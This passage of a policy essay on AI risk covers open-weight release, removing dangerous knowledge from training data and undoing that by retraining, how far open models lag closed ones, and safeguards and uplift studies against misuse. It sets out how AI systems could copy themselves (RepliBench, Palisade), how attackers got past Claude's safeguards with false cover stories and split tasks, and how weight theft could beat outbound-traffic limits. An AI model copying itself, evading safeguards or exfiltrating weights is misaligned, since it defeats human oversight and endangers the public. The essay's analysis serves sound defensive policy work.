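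These results call for caution. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined person could easily run a longer one with more computing power. The questions tested background knowledge, not the ability to make anything. A filtered model could also use dangerous information that someone gave it, such as a scientific abstract. An added safeguard reduced this problem, but nothing the team tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if a capable model is much better than its user at finding and applying such information.

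Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering did little for gpt-oss. They conclude that it works best when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and worse for narrow topics or general attitudes such as a willingness to refuse. Hacking is especially hard to filter out because repairing insecure code requires knowing what makes it insecure. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI also retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Such a test covers only the methods of attack that the testers thought of, but it is worth doing before every open release because nobody can act on the result afterwards.

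The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, its leading open-weight model. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software and reduced it before publishing the weights. The model was still strong at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three simulated networks.

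### A lead measured in months

Open models have followed closed ones at a short distance for some time, though the distance depends on what one measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on a general index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for hacking ability at the research group Epoch AI. The table adds earlier estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

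| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 |

The gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Tests with public questions may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 tests, put the gap at four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. None of these comparisons can include the more capable closed models that developers may have but have not released.

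Even so, a restriction that applies only to closed models mostly delays access to dangerous abilities. Suppose a new closed model can do something dangerous, and a government makes its developer check the identity of every customer who wants to use that ability. If an open model can do the same thing six months later, people who would fail the check can download it and run it unsupervised. The rule still covers everyone who prefers the convenience of a hosted service, as well as the newest abilities, which usually appear in closed models first. But the delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare, for instance by repairing vulnerable software.

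In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete software attacks at a comparable level, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Epoch AI later used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic's restriction had kept this level of hacking ability out of general release for about five months.

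The length of the delay depends partly on policy. The House committee says that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on them. If so, better account checks on closed models might lengthen the delay as well as limit direct misuse. Governments could also ask companies that rent out computing power to check who is running large numbers of copies, which would cover open models too.

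### The case for openness

Releasing a model's weights has benefits that a hosted service cannot fully reproduce. Researchers who have the weights can examine the model's inner workings, repeat one another's experiments and publish the results without asking the developer. METR's researchers could not question the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI restricted access to it, which a developer cannot do once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the frontier.

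Open models also protect privacy. A hospital can summarise patients' notes on its own machines without sending them to a technology company, and a newspaper can do the same with a source's documents. A downloaded model also stays the same unless its user changes it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, some users protested, but they could have kept using the model if they had owned copies.

Open models can also be cheaper to run. When AISI ran long hacking exercises, one run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cheap models that anyone can adapt let small companies compete with large ones, and let people in poorer countries build tools in languages that big developers neglect. Defenders benefit too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself.

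The argument about power matters most in the long run. If a few companies control the only capable models, those companies, and any government able to pressure them, can decide what everyone else may ask and build. They can raise prices, cut off a critic or quietly change the answers. An off switch that reaches every copy is a safety measure if responsible people control it, but others could use it for coercion, and nobody can promise who will control it in twenty years. Anyone alarmed by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whichever side they support, has some reason to want models that no supplier can withdraw.

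These are good reasons to publish most models. They are weaker for the first model with a new and seriously dangerous ability, because most of the benefits would survive a delay and the harm could not be undone. For example, researchers could have supervised access to the weights before release. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch how people use them before giving up control. Moonshot served Kimi K3.1 Pro from its own computers for eleven days before publishing the weights, which left little time to observe how people used it.

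Openness also does not remove all concentrations of power. Training a leading model is so expensive that the public depends on a few organisations choosing to publish the next one. In the United States this has become an argument about China. In November 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, reported that American companies were widely adopting Chinese open models because these were cheap, adaptable and good. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the examples of Airbnb, which uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, and DoorDash, which has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

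Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the chairs as warning that once Chinese open-weight models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the chairs' foreword, those figures refer to earlier Chinese technology, such as Huawei's network equipment, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion replacement programme. According to the foreword, replacing AI models "can take months of work", and DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take six months. Removing the models from the whole economy could plausibly take years, because people copy, adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from. Months seems a closer estimate for a single company that knows which models it runs.

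Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, and Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. The chairs also report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. The main danger of open release is that copies cannot be recalled, but this also protects users from losing access. Beijing could withhold new models, but neither it nor Washington could recall the copies that Airbnb and DoorDash already have.

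### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments have tried before to control something that anyone could copy. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and people abroad were soon using it. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

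To comply with the export rules, many American companies sold foreign customers a weakened product. Its keys were typically 40 bits long, so there were only 2^40, or about a trillion, possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to find one by trying possible keys on borrowed computers. A 128-bit key, which Americans could buy at home, has about 3 × 10^38 possibilities, far too many to try. Foreign firms met the demand for stronger encryption. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

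The controls probably delayed strong encryption in the products most people used, since few companies wanted to maintain two versions, but they hardly hindered anyone determined to have it. Restrictions on closed AI models would probably work similarly. The controls also did lasting damage, because the weakened encryption they led to was hard to recall. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

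Losing control of encryption software is less worrying than losing control of an AI model, though. PGP, which scrambles messages, can help a criminal hide a plan, but it cannot write the plan or carry it out, as an agent running on an open model might. Most uses of encryption are also protective, and online shopping and banking came to depend on the kind the government had tried to keep from being exported.

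The other difference makes AI easier to control, at least for now. A good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, so stopping Zimmermann alone would have achieved little. Only a few organisations can train a model near the frontier, so withholding their models would make a large difference, but only if all of them did it. The House committee reports, however, that China's State Council has directed the building of an open AI ecosystem with "international influence".

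### Could a system copy itself?

PGP spread because people chose to copy it, and so far open models have spread the same way. An AI system might one day make its own copies. It would have to obtain its weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, install itself there and keep running without anyone shutting it down. If copies could do this repeatedly and evade efforts to track them down, the result could meet the definition of loss of control.

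Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI turned these steps into 65 tasks, in 20 groups, in *RepliBench* (2025). Given ten attempts at each task, the best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the groups. Models could rent computers from a cloud provider and copy weights out of a lightly guarded system, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, AISI put the success rate of leading models on its self-copying tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023, but judged that a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed.

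A model that passes separate tasks may not be able to do them all in a row. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested a longer sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Its agents broke into other machines on a test network and started a working copy of an open model there, which could then attack the next machine. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. However, it copied a smaller open model, not itself, and the researchers had deliberately made the machines vulnerable. A real network would have defenders, and most of its computers could not run a large model.

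Computing power is still a serious obstacle. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A fast office connection of one gigabit per second could download them in about three hours. But running the model would take at least seven data-centre chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice probably eight. At $4 an hour per chip, eight chips cost about $23,000 a month. A copy would have to earn that money, steal it, find a human backer or take over somebody else's chips without being noticed.

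An AI system running on an open model can download its own weights like anyone else, whereas a closed model would have to get its weights past its developer's security. The computing power needed for a given level of ability is also falling. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models of a year or less earlier. A self-copying system would probably not be the most capable one in existence, and people trying to stop it could use better models, but it could still be hard to remove.

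### Organisms that spread by themselves

Biologists already have to deal with things that copy themselves. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a rabbit-killing virus on Wardang Island, off South Australia, when it escaped to the mainland, probably on flying insects. It killed millions of rabbits. In 1997 New Zealand's government decided against importing the virus, but farmers soon smuggled it in and spread it. The virus is still in both countries. A government's decision not to release something has little effect if anyone with a sample can release it, and the same is true of a file of model weights.

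Gene drives are a newer and more deliberate example. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so that nearly all offspring inherit it. If *p* is the drive's share of all copies of the gene in a population, and the drive works perfectly without harming its carriers, the share without it in the next generation is (1 − *p*)². After *n* generations the share without it is

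(1 − *p*)^(2^*n*).

Starting from 1%, the drive reaches 72% after seven generations and more than 99% after nine, which could take less than a year for mosquitoes. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at about 1%. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London put a drive that makes females infertile into caged malaria mosquitoes, and the populations died out within 7 to 11 generations. Such a drive could save many lives, but a small release might eventually affect the species across a continent.

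Researchers have therefore looked for limits they can build in beforehand. In a "daisy chain" drive, element C helps B to spread and B helps A, but nothing helps C. C becomes rarer with each generation, so B eventually stops spreading, and then A does. Other designs spread only where carriers already exceed a certain share of the population, so a few escaped insects would die out. Researchers have also worked on reversing drives, and in 2021 a team showed that mosquitoes carrying an "anti-drive" gene could stop a drive from wiping out a caged population. Reversal differs from recall because it requires releasing a second engineered organism and may leave some of the altered genes behind.

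Open-weight models have no good equivalent. A file does not weaken as people copy it, and a user could remove any expiry date from the software around it. Vermeer considers, as a last resort, software that finds and deletes copies, but it would miss any copy on a disconnected drive. Casper and colleagues discuss tying a model to particular secure chips, or publishing it in an encrypted form that works only with the developer's help. The encryption methods can so far handle models with tens of millions of weights, roughly a hundred thousand times fewer than Kimi K3. Either approach would also remove much of the independence that makes people want open weights.

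Yet a model is easier to contain than an organism in one important way, because it does nothing until somebody runs it. Mosquitoes find their own food, and a gene drive keeps spreading after its makers have run out of money or changed their minds. Running the largest models takes chips, electricity and cooling that somebody has to pay for. A government that cannot recall the weights can still find the data centres able to run thousands of copies at once, but it is much less likely to find one copy of a smaller model on a home computer.

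## Misuse by people who are allowed to use the system

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can choose which requests to answer, but it often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one. For example, a hospital's security staff might ask for the weak points in its network in order to repair them, and a criminal might ask the same question in order to attack it. The developer has only the words of the request and a few details about the account, and either may be misleading.

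Large projects are even harder to judge because they consist of small jobs. Someone building a fake bank website needs a login page, a database and a logo, which honest web designers also ask for every day.

In biology, even a long record of someone's work may not reveal its purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Another had Claude draft a grant application about how poxviruses evade the immune system. The scientists had bypassed Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries. Anthropic closed their accounts but does not claim that any of them intended harm.

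Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked outside experts about the cases. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, pointed out that all the work involved diseases that already threaten public health. He thought it impossible to determine whether any of it belonged to a weapons programme. The secrecy could be a sign of one, or the scientists may simply have wanted the best tools for their careers. Anthropic, quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, says sophisticated users exploit this ambiguity to keep "a kind of 'plausible deniability'".

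### Layers of safeguards

Developers use several safeguards in sequence, starting with training the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusal adds almost nothing to the cost of running a request and works best when the request is openly harmful. In one Iranian case, Anthropic found that Claude had refused nine out of ten plainly malicious direct requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller sessions.

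Refusal can also block honest users. Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, asked four chatbots 73 harmless science questions, phrased as a beginner would ask them. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have refused some of them as dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro did very well on the harmless questions but seems to have missed the harmful intent in a second set. This was one researcher's small test, but it illustrates a choice every developer faces, because a model that treats more requests as dangerous is usually less helpful.

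The next layer is a filter, usually a smaller AI model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get forbidden answers succeeded without filters and 4.4% succeeded with them, but the filters required about 24% more computing. A version that needs less computing, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), blocked only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

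When real attempts at misuse are rare, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in a million comes from a weapons project, and the filter catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the rest. In a billion requests, it would flag 990 harmful ones and about 500,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 500 would be right. Most of the false alarms would involve biologists and doctors, because their questions most resemble the dangerous ones.

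Account checks can keep out people the developer has already banned and make it harder for them to start again under a new name. They also require honest users to give up some privacy and may exclude people who lack the right documents. The checks verify only the account, so someone else can still use it. Two of Anthropic's five biology cases involved resellers that passed on other people's requests. In a separate criminal case, an intruder used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks.

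Under tiered access, a developer offers its models' most dangerous abilities only to customers who have shown that they need them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, consider access control the most important layer, because the others work only while the developer controls the model, and publishing the weights ends that control. Tiered access had some effect in the bird flu case, where Anthropic's filters confined the researcher to its weakest models. It disadvantages scientists who have a good reason to ask but no well-known institution to vouch for them, or whose country counts against them.

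Monitoring for patterns across many requests can detect a project whose separate parts seem ordinary. It requires the developer to examine what customers write, and it often detects misuse only after the model has helped. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on the service's own computers with a different model, so the ban did not affect it. A banned user can also switch to another model provider. In one of the biology cases, when Claude refused requests, a reseller sent them to models with more permissive safeguards.

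Five safeguards that each missed one attempt in ten would together miss only one in 100,000 if they failed independently, but a false story that gets past the model may also get past the filter. Adding safeguards therefore gives the most protection when they rely on different evidence, as a filter and an identity check do.

Determined experts have still defeated the combination. The UK AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 leading systems, reported in December 2025 that it had found a general way past the safeguards of every system it had tried. But for biological questions, its experts needed ten minutes to do this with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. That much expert work would deter many people, though probably not a government or a well-funded group.

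### How an uplift study works

How much safeguards matter depends on the uplift an AI system would give without them, meaning how much more a person could do towards a harmful end with the system than with the other means available. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices who wanted to make biological weapons.

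An uplift study resembles a drug trial. Researchers recruit people who know about as much as the users they are worried about and randomly divide them into two groups. Both groups get the same task and internet access, and one also gets AI. Graders then score the results without knowing who had AI. Because the groups were random, a large difference in scores is probably due to the AI. For safety, participants use harmless substitutes for dangerous materials or only write a plan.

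*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices worked through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught the techniques. One group could use the leading AI models of the time with their safety filters off.

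Two other studies used only computer-based or written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had people with a little scientific training write attack plans. Experts graded the plans, but nobody carried them out.

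| Trial | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Eight sets of biology problems on screen | With AI, novices were 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Clear uplift for radiological plans only |

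The laboratory result is less reassuring than it looks. Only four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did get further through almost every stage, and 69% of them kept cells alive and growing, against 55% of the others. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the improvement at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6.

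Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. However, they used models from the first half of 2025 through a research tool, so a customer today may have a different experience.

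Before they began, Gupta and colleagues decided to count uplift as material only if AI improved both new and existing plans, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the grading scale. After the radiological plans met that standard, Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, and the model no longer provided material uplift on a retest. Developers can use uplift studies this way to find and fix problems before release. However, the grades were only experts' guesses about whether a plan would work.

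Results also depend on which tools the control group has. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that the company Reflection ran before releasing its open-weight model Beam. The trial compared help from Beam with help from Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. This is a sensible way to measure what one more release adds. But if every developer compares its model with the latest open one, each release may look harmless while the help available to everyone keeps growing.

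Trials are also slow. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used models from summer 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months and advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

### Skill, materials and bad advice

Many biologists attribute the weak laboratory results to a lack of tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down, such as how to recognise unhealthy cells by eye. The trial offers some support for this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a description.

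In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) blame the models' advice as well. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, reread the transcripts and notebooks for one task, which required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

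Participants who chose correctly therefore had a 41% success rate at the hands-on step, whereas the original count implied about 21%. The higher figure probably overstates the whole group's laboratory skill, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The reanalysis still seriously weakens the idea that poor laboratory skill was the main obstacle. It also makes the trial a poor guide to current models, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

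Others at SecureBio think people exaggerate the obstacle. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish basic techniques, which a beginner can learn in weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. But learning each technique is different from completing a long project in which every step has to work, and so far there is no public evidence of novices completing such a project with AI.

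The trial also did not test whether participants could obtain materials, because Hong and colleagues gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies. Even with better advice, a real attacker would have to find these without attracting attention.

Trained biologists may be more worrying users than novices, because they already have the hands-on skill and can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Chan and colleagues expect them to mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents can help experts run specialised biological design software and test many more designs. No large controlled trial has yet measured how much AI helps experts do dangerous work, and such a trial would be harder to run safely than one with novices.

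Robots may eventually do more of the hands-on work. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes a machine called Adam that planned experiments on yeast, carried them out with laboratory robots and made new discoveries. Chan and colleagues describe more recent experiments in which a robot correctly assembled pieces of DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. Such robots would reduce the need for skill, but their owners can require approval before they run a risky experiment.

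### Hacking: harm already seen

Attacking computers does not require a laboratory, and AI companies have already documented many such attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and gave it small tasks without revealing their purpose. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

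Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, closing accounts and notifying victims as it found them.

By 2026 ordinary criminals were working in a similar way. In one case from Anthropic's September report, suspected members of a criminal network called ShinyHunters used AI agents to steal login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The agents did nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products recognised it. These were the most notable cases Anthropic had found, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat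 Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a broader sample of 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware.

A company's records cover only its own customers, so national figures are a useful check. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not fundamentally new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

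Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is nearly eight times the earlier daily rate, which is good evidence of a sudden rise in attacks. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the figures are weaker evidence of how much of the rise AI caused, because they cover every kind of intruder and one flaw in a popular product can produce many reports at once.

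### Hacking: ability measured in tests

Scores on tests of what models can do have risen even faster. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In December the institute reported on a much harder network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The network was well protected, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without help in every run they completed, which the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. Both did original security research along the way, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

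The institute thinks this supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

The test differed from a real attack in several ways. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A real security team might have noticed the intrusion and blocked it. But real attackers can choose their targets, and many companies are much less well protected than the test network.

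Another set of tests, on real software and hardware, suggests that the models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39% success rate on "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

The attackers that Anthropic documented used its weaker models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards on the strongest models may have worked, attackers may not yet have needed models that strong, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. In any of these cases, the harm seen by late 2026 is weak evidence of what would happen if an ability like GPT-6.2 Astra's became available without safeguards.

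### Chemical weapons and the limits of money

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, made the best-known attempt by a private group to produce weapons of mass destruction, but it achieved much less than its leaders wanted. It recruited science graduates in the early 1990s and spent an estimated $30 million on chemical weapons. It also tried to make biological weapons. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but they had used a harmless vaccine strain, and neighbours reported only a bad smell.

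The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. Its attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and injured thousands. But the factory it built to make sarin by the tonne never worked properly, and the batch used on the subway was small and impure. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011), concluded that chemical weapons were much easier for the cult to make than biological ones.

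Aum's record is strong evidence that money and degrees are not enough. It is weaker evidence about people who have AI, because some of the cult's failures came from poor choices that a knowledgeable adviser could have corrected. Advice alone would not have solved other problems, such as leaks and broken equipment.

Aum bought many of its chemicals openly through companies it controlled, and Japan had no law against possessing sarin until after the subway attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member countries, made such a project harder to hide. The treaty divides the most worrying chemicals into three lists. Nerve agents are on the strictest list, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of the chemicals on it, for purposes such as medicine and protection research. The other two lists cover chemicals with more industrial uses, which companies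 must declare if they make or use significant amounts. International inspectors visit the companies to check.

Chemicals, like questions to a chatbot, can serve harmless or harmful purposes. Chlorine has killed people in war, but it also disinfects drinking water and is too widely used to list. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans any toxic chemical held to do harm, whether or not it is listed. Inspectors mainly use the lists to decide where to look. They can then compare how much of an ingredient entered a factory with how much pesticide left it. They can't check text by quantity in this way, because one good answer may be enough to do harm and whoever has it can copy it for free.

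The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well against declared weapons, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that member countries had declared. It works less well when a government is willing to lie. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and its forces used sarin again in 2017.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biology has a similar point of control at the companies that make DNA to order. A dangerous sequence can't harm anyone until someone turns it into a physical molecule, and most laboratories buy their DNA from a supplier. Many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

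Screening depends largely on whether a sequence resembles known dangerous ones, and AI has made that test less reliable. Chan and colleagues report that Wittmann and colleagues found protein-design software could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening often missed. Wittmann's team reported the weakness privately, and updated screening caught far more of the altered versions. Chan and colleagues recommend also screening for what a sequence does.

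Screening standards also differ between suppliers, and one company cannot see what a customer has ordered from another. Some laboratories now make DNA on their own desktop machines, so no outside company checks the order. Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build screening into these machines and suppliers to share information about suspicious orders. Both measures are practical and would work regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer had used.

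### Which harmful uses still need a physical step

A physical step gives someone other than the AI developer a chance to intervene. The following table gives examples, several from Anthropic's cases.

| Harmful use | Physical step | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | Obtaining DNA or a sample, then laboratory work | DNA suppliers, biosafety regulators |
| Chemical weapon | Buying ingredients and equipment | Chemical companies, inspectors |
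| Guided rocket | Buying parts, test flights | Export authorities |
| Extortion by hacking | None before the payment | Network owners, then banks and police |
| Espionage or surveillance by computer | None beyond running the software | Network owners, telephone companies |

In the rocket example, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. A failed launch uses up parts and time and makes the project harder to keep secret, whereas a failed hacking attempt may cost a few cents and can be repeated at once.

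AI can also help people evade physical controls. Anthropic found a buyer at a Moscow design bureau using Claude to find foreign middlemen and draft documents that hid where goods were going. Each request looked like ordinary office work, but the buyer's own briefings described the aim as evading European trade controls. Customs officers could still stop the parcels, but the false paperwork was more convincing.

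Hacking offers fewer such chances. Police may be able to trace the money when extortionists collect it, but a spy who only wants to read someone's email needs no ingredients, delivery or payment. Once the AI developer's safeguards have failed, stopping that spy is up to whoever runs the email system.

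## Theft of models, nuclear material and cyber weapons

A thief who copies a model's weights has the same access as a user of an open-weight model, free from the developer's filters and monitoring. But the developer did not choose to release the model and may not know that a copy exists.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 security and AI experts, explains why weights are the main target. Training a model takes chips, data and years of research. It reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are the finished product, so someone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it, whereas stealing only the training data leaves the other costs. Running GPT-4 cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words.

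### How long it takes to copy a model

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. That is 8 trillion bits. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. If the developer limits everything leaving the computers that hold the weights to 0.25 megabits per second, the same theft takes

8 × 10^12 ÷ (2.5 × 10^5) = 32 million seconds,

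or about a year. Leading open models were only three to seven months behind closed ones in late 2026, so by the time the thief had finished, anyone could probably download something better. The limit also works however the thief got in, provided the thief cannot switch it off.

The limit above is difficult to apply because customers' answers have to leave the same computers. If 700 million people each received one 2,000-character answer a week, the service would send 1.4 terabytes, which is more than the weights. That would require about 18.5 megabits per second, 74 times the limit. A thief who took over all of that traffic would have the weights in five days, but customers would notice that their answers had stopped. Using only 1% of the traffic would take 500 days. Real services send much more than 1.4 terabytes a week, especially if they produce images or video.

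A developer can compress its model's answers and set a lower limit on outgoing network traffic, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that a thief can compress the weights too. Reducing them to a quarter of their size would cut the time needed for a year-long theft to three months. Developers also need to move weights to new data centres, and a limit on network traffic would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

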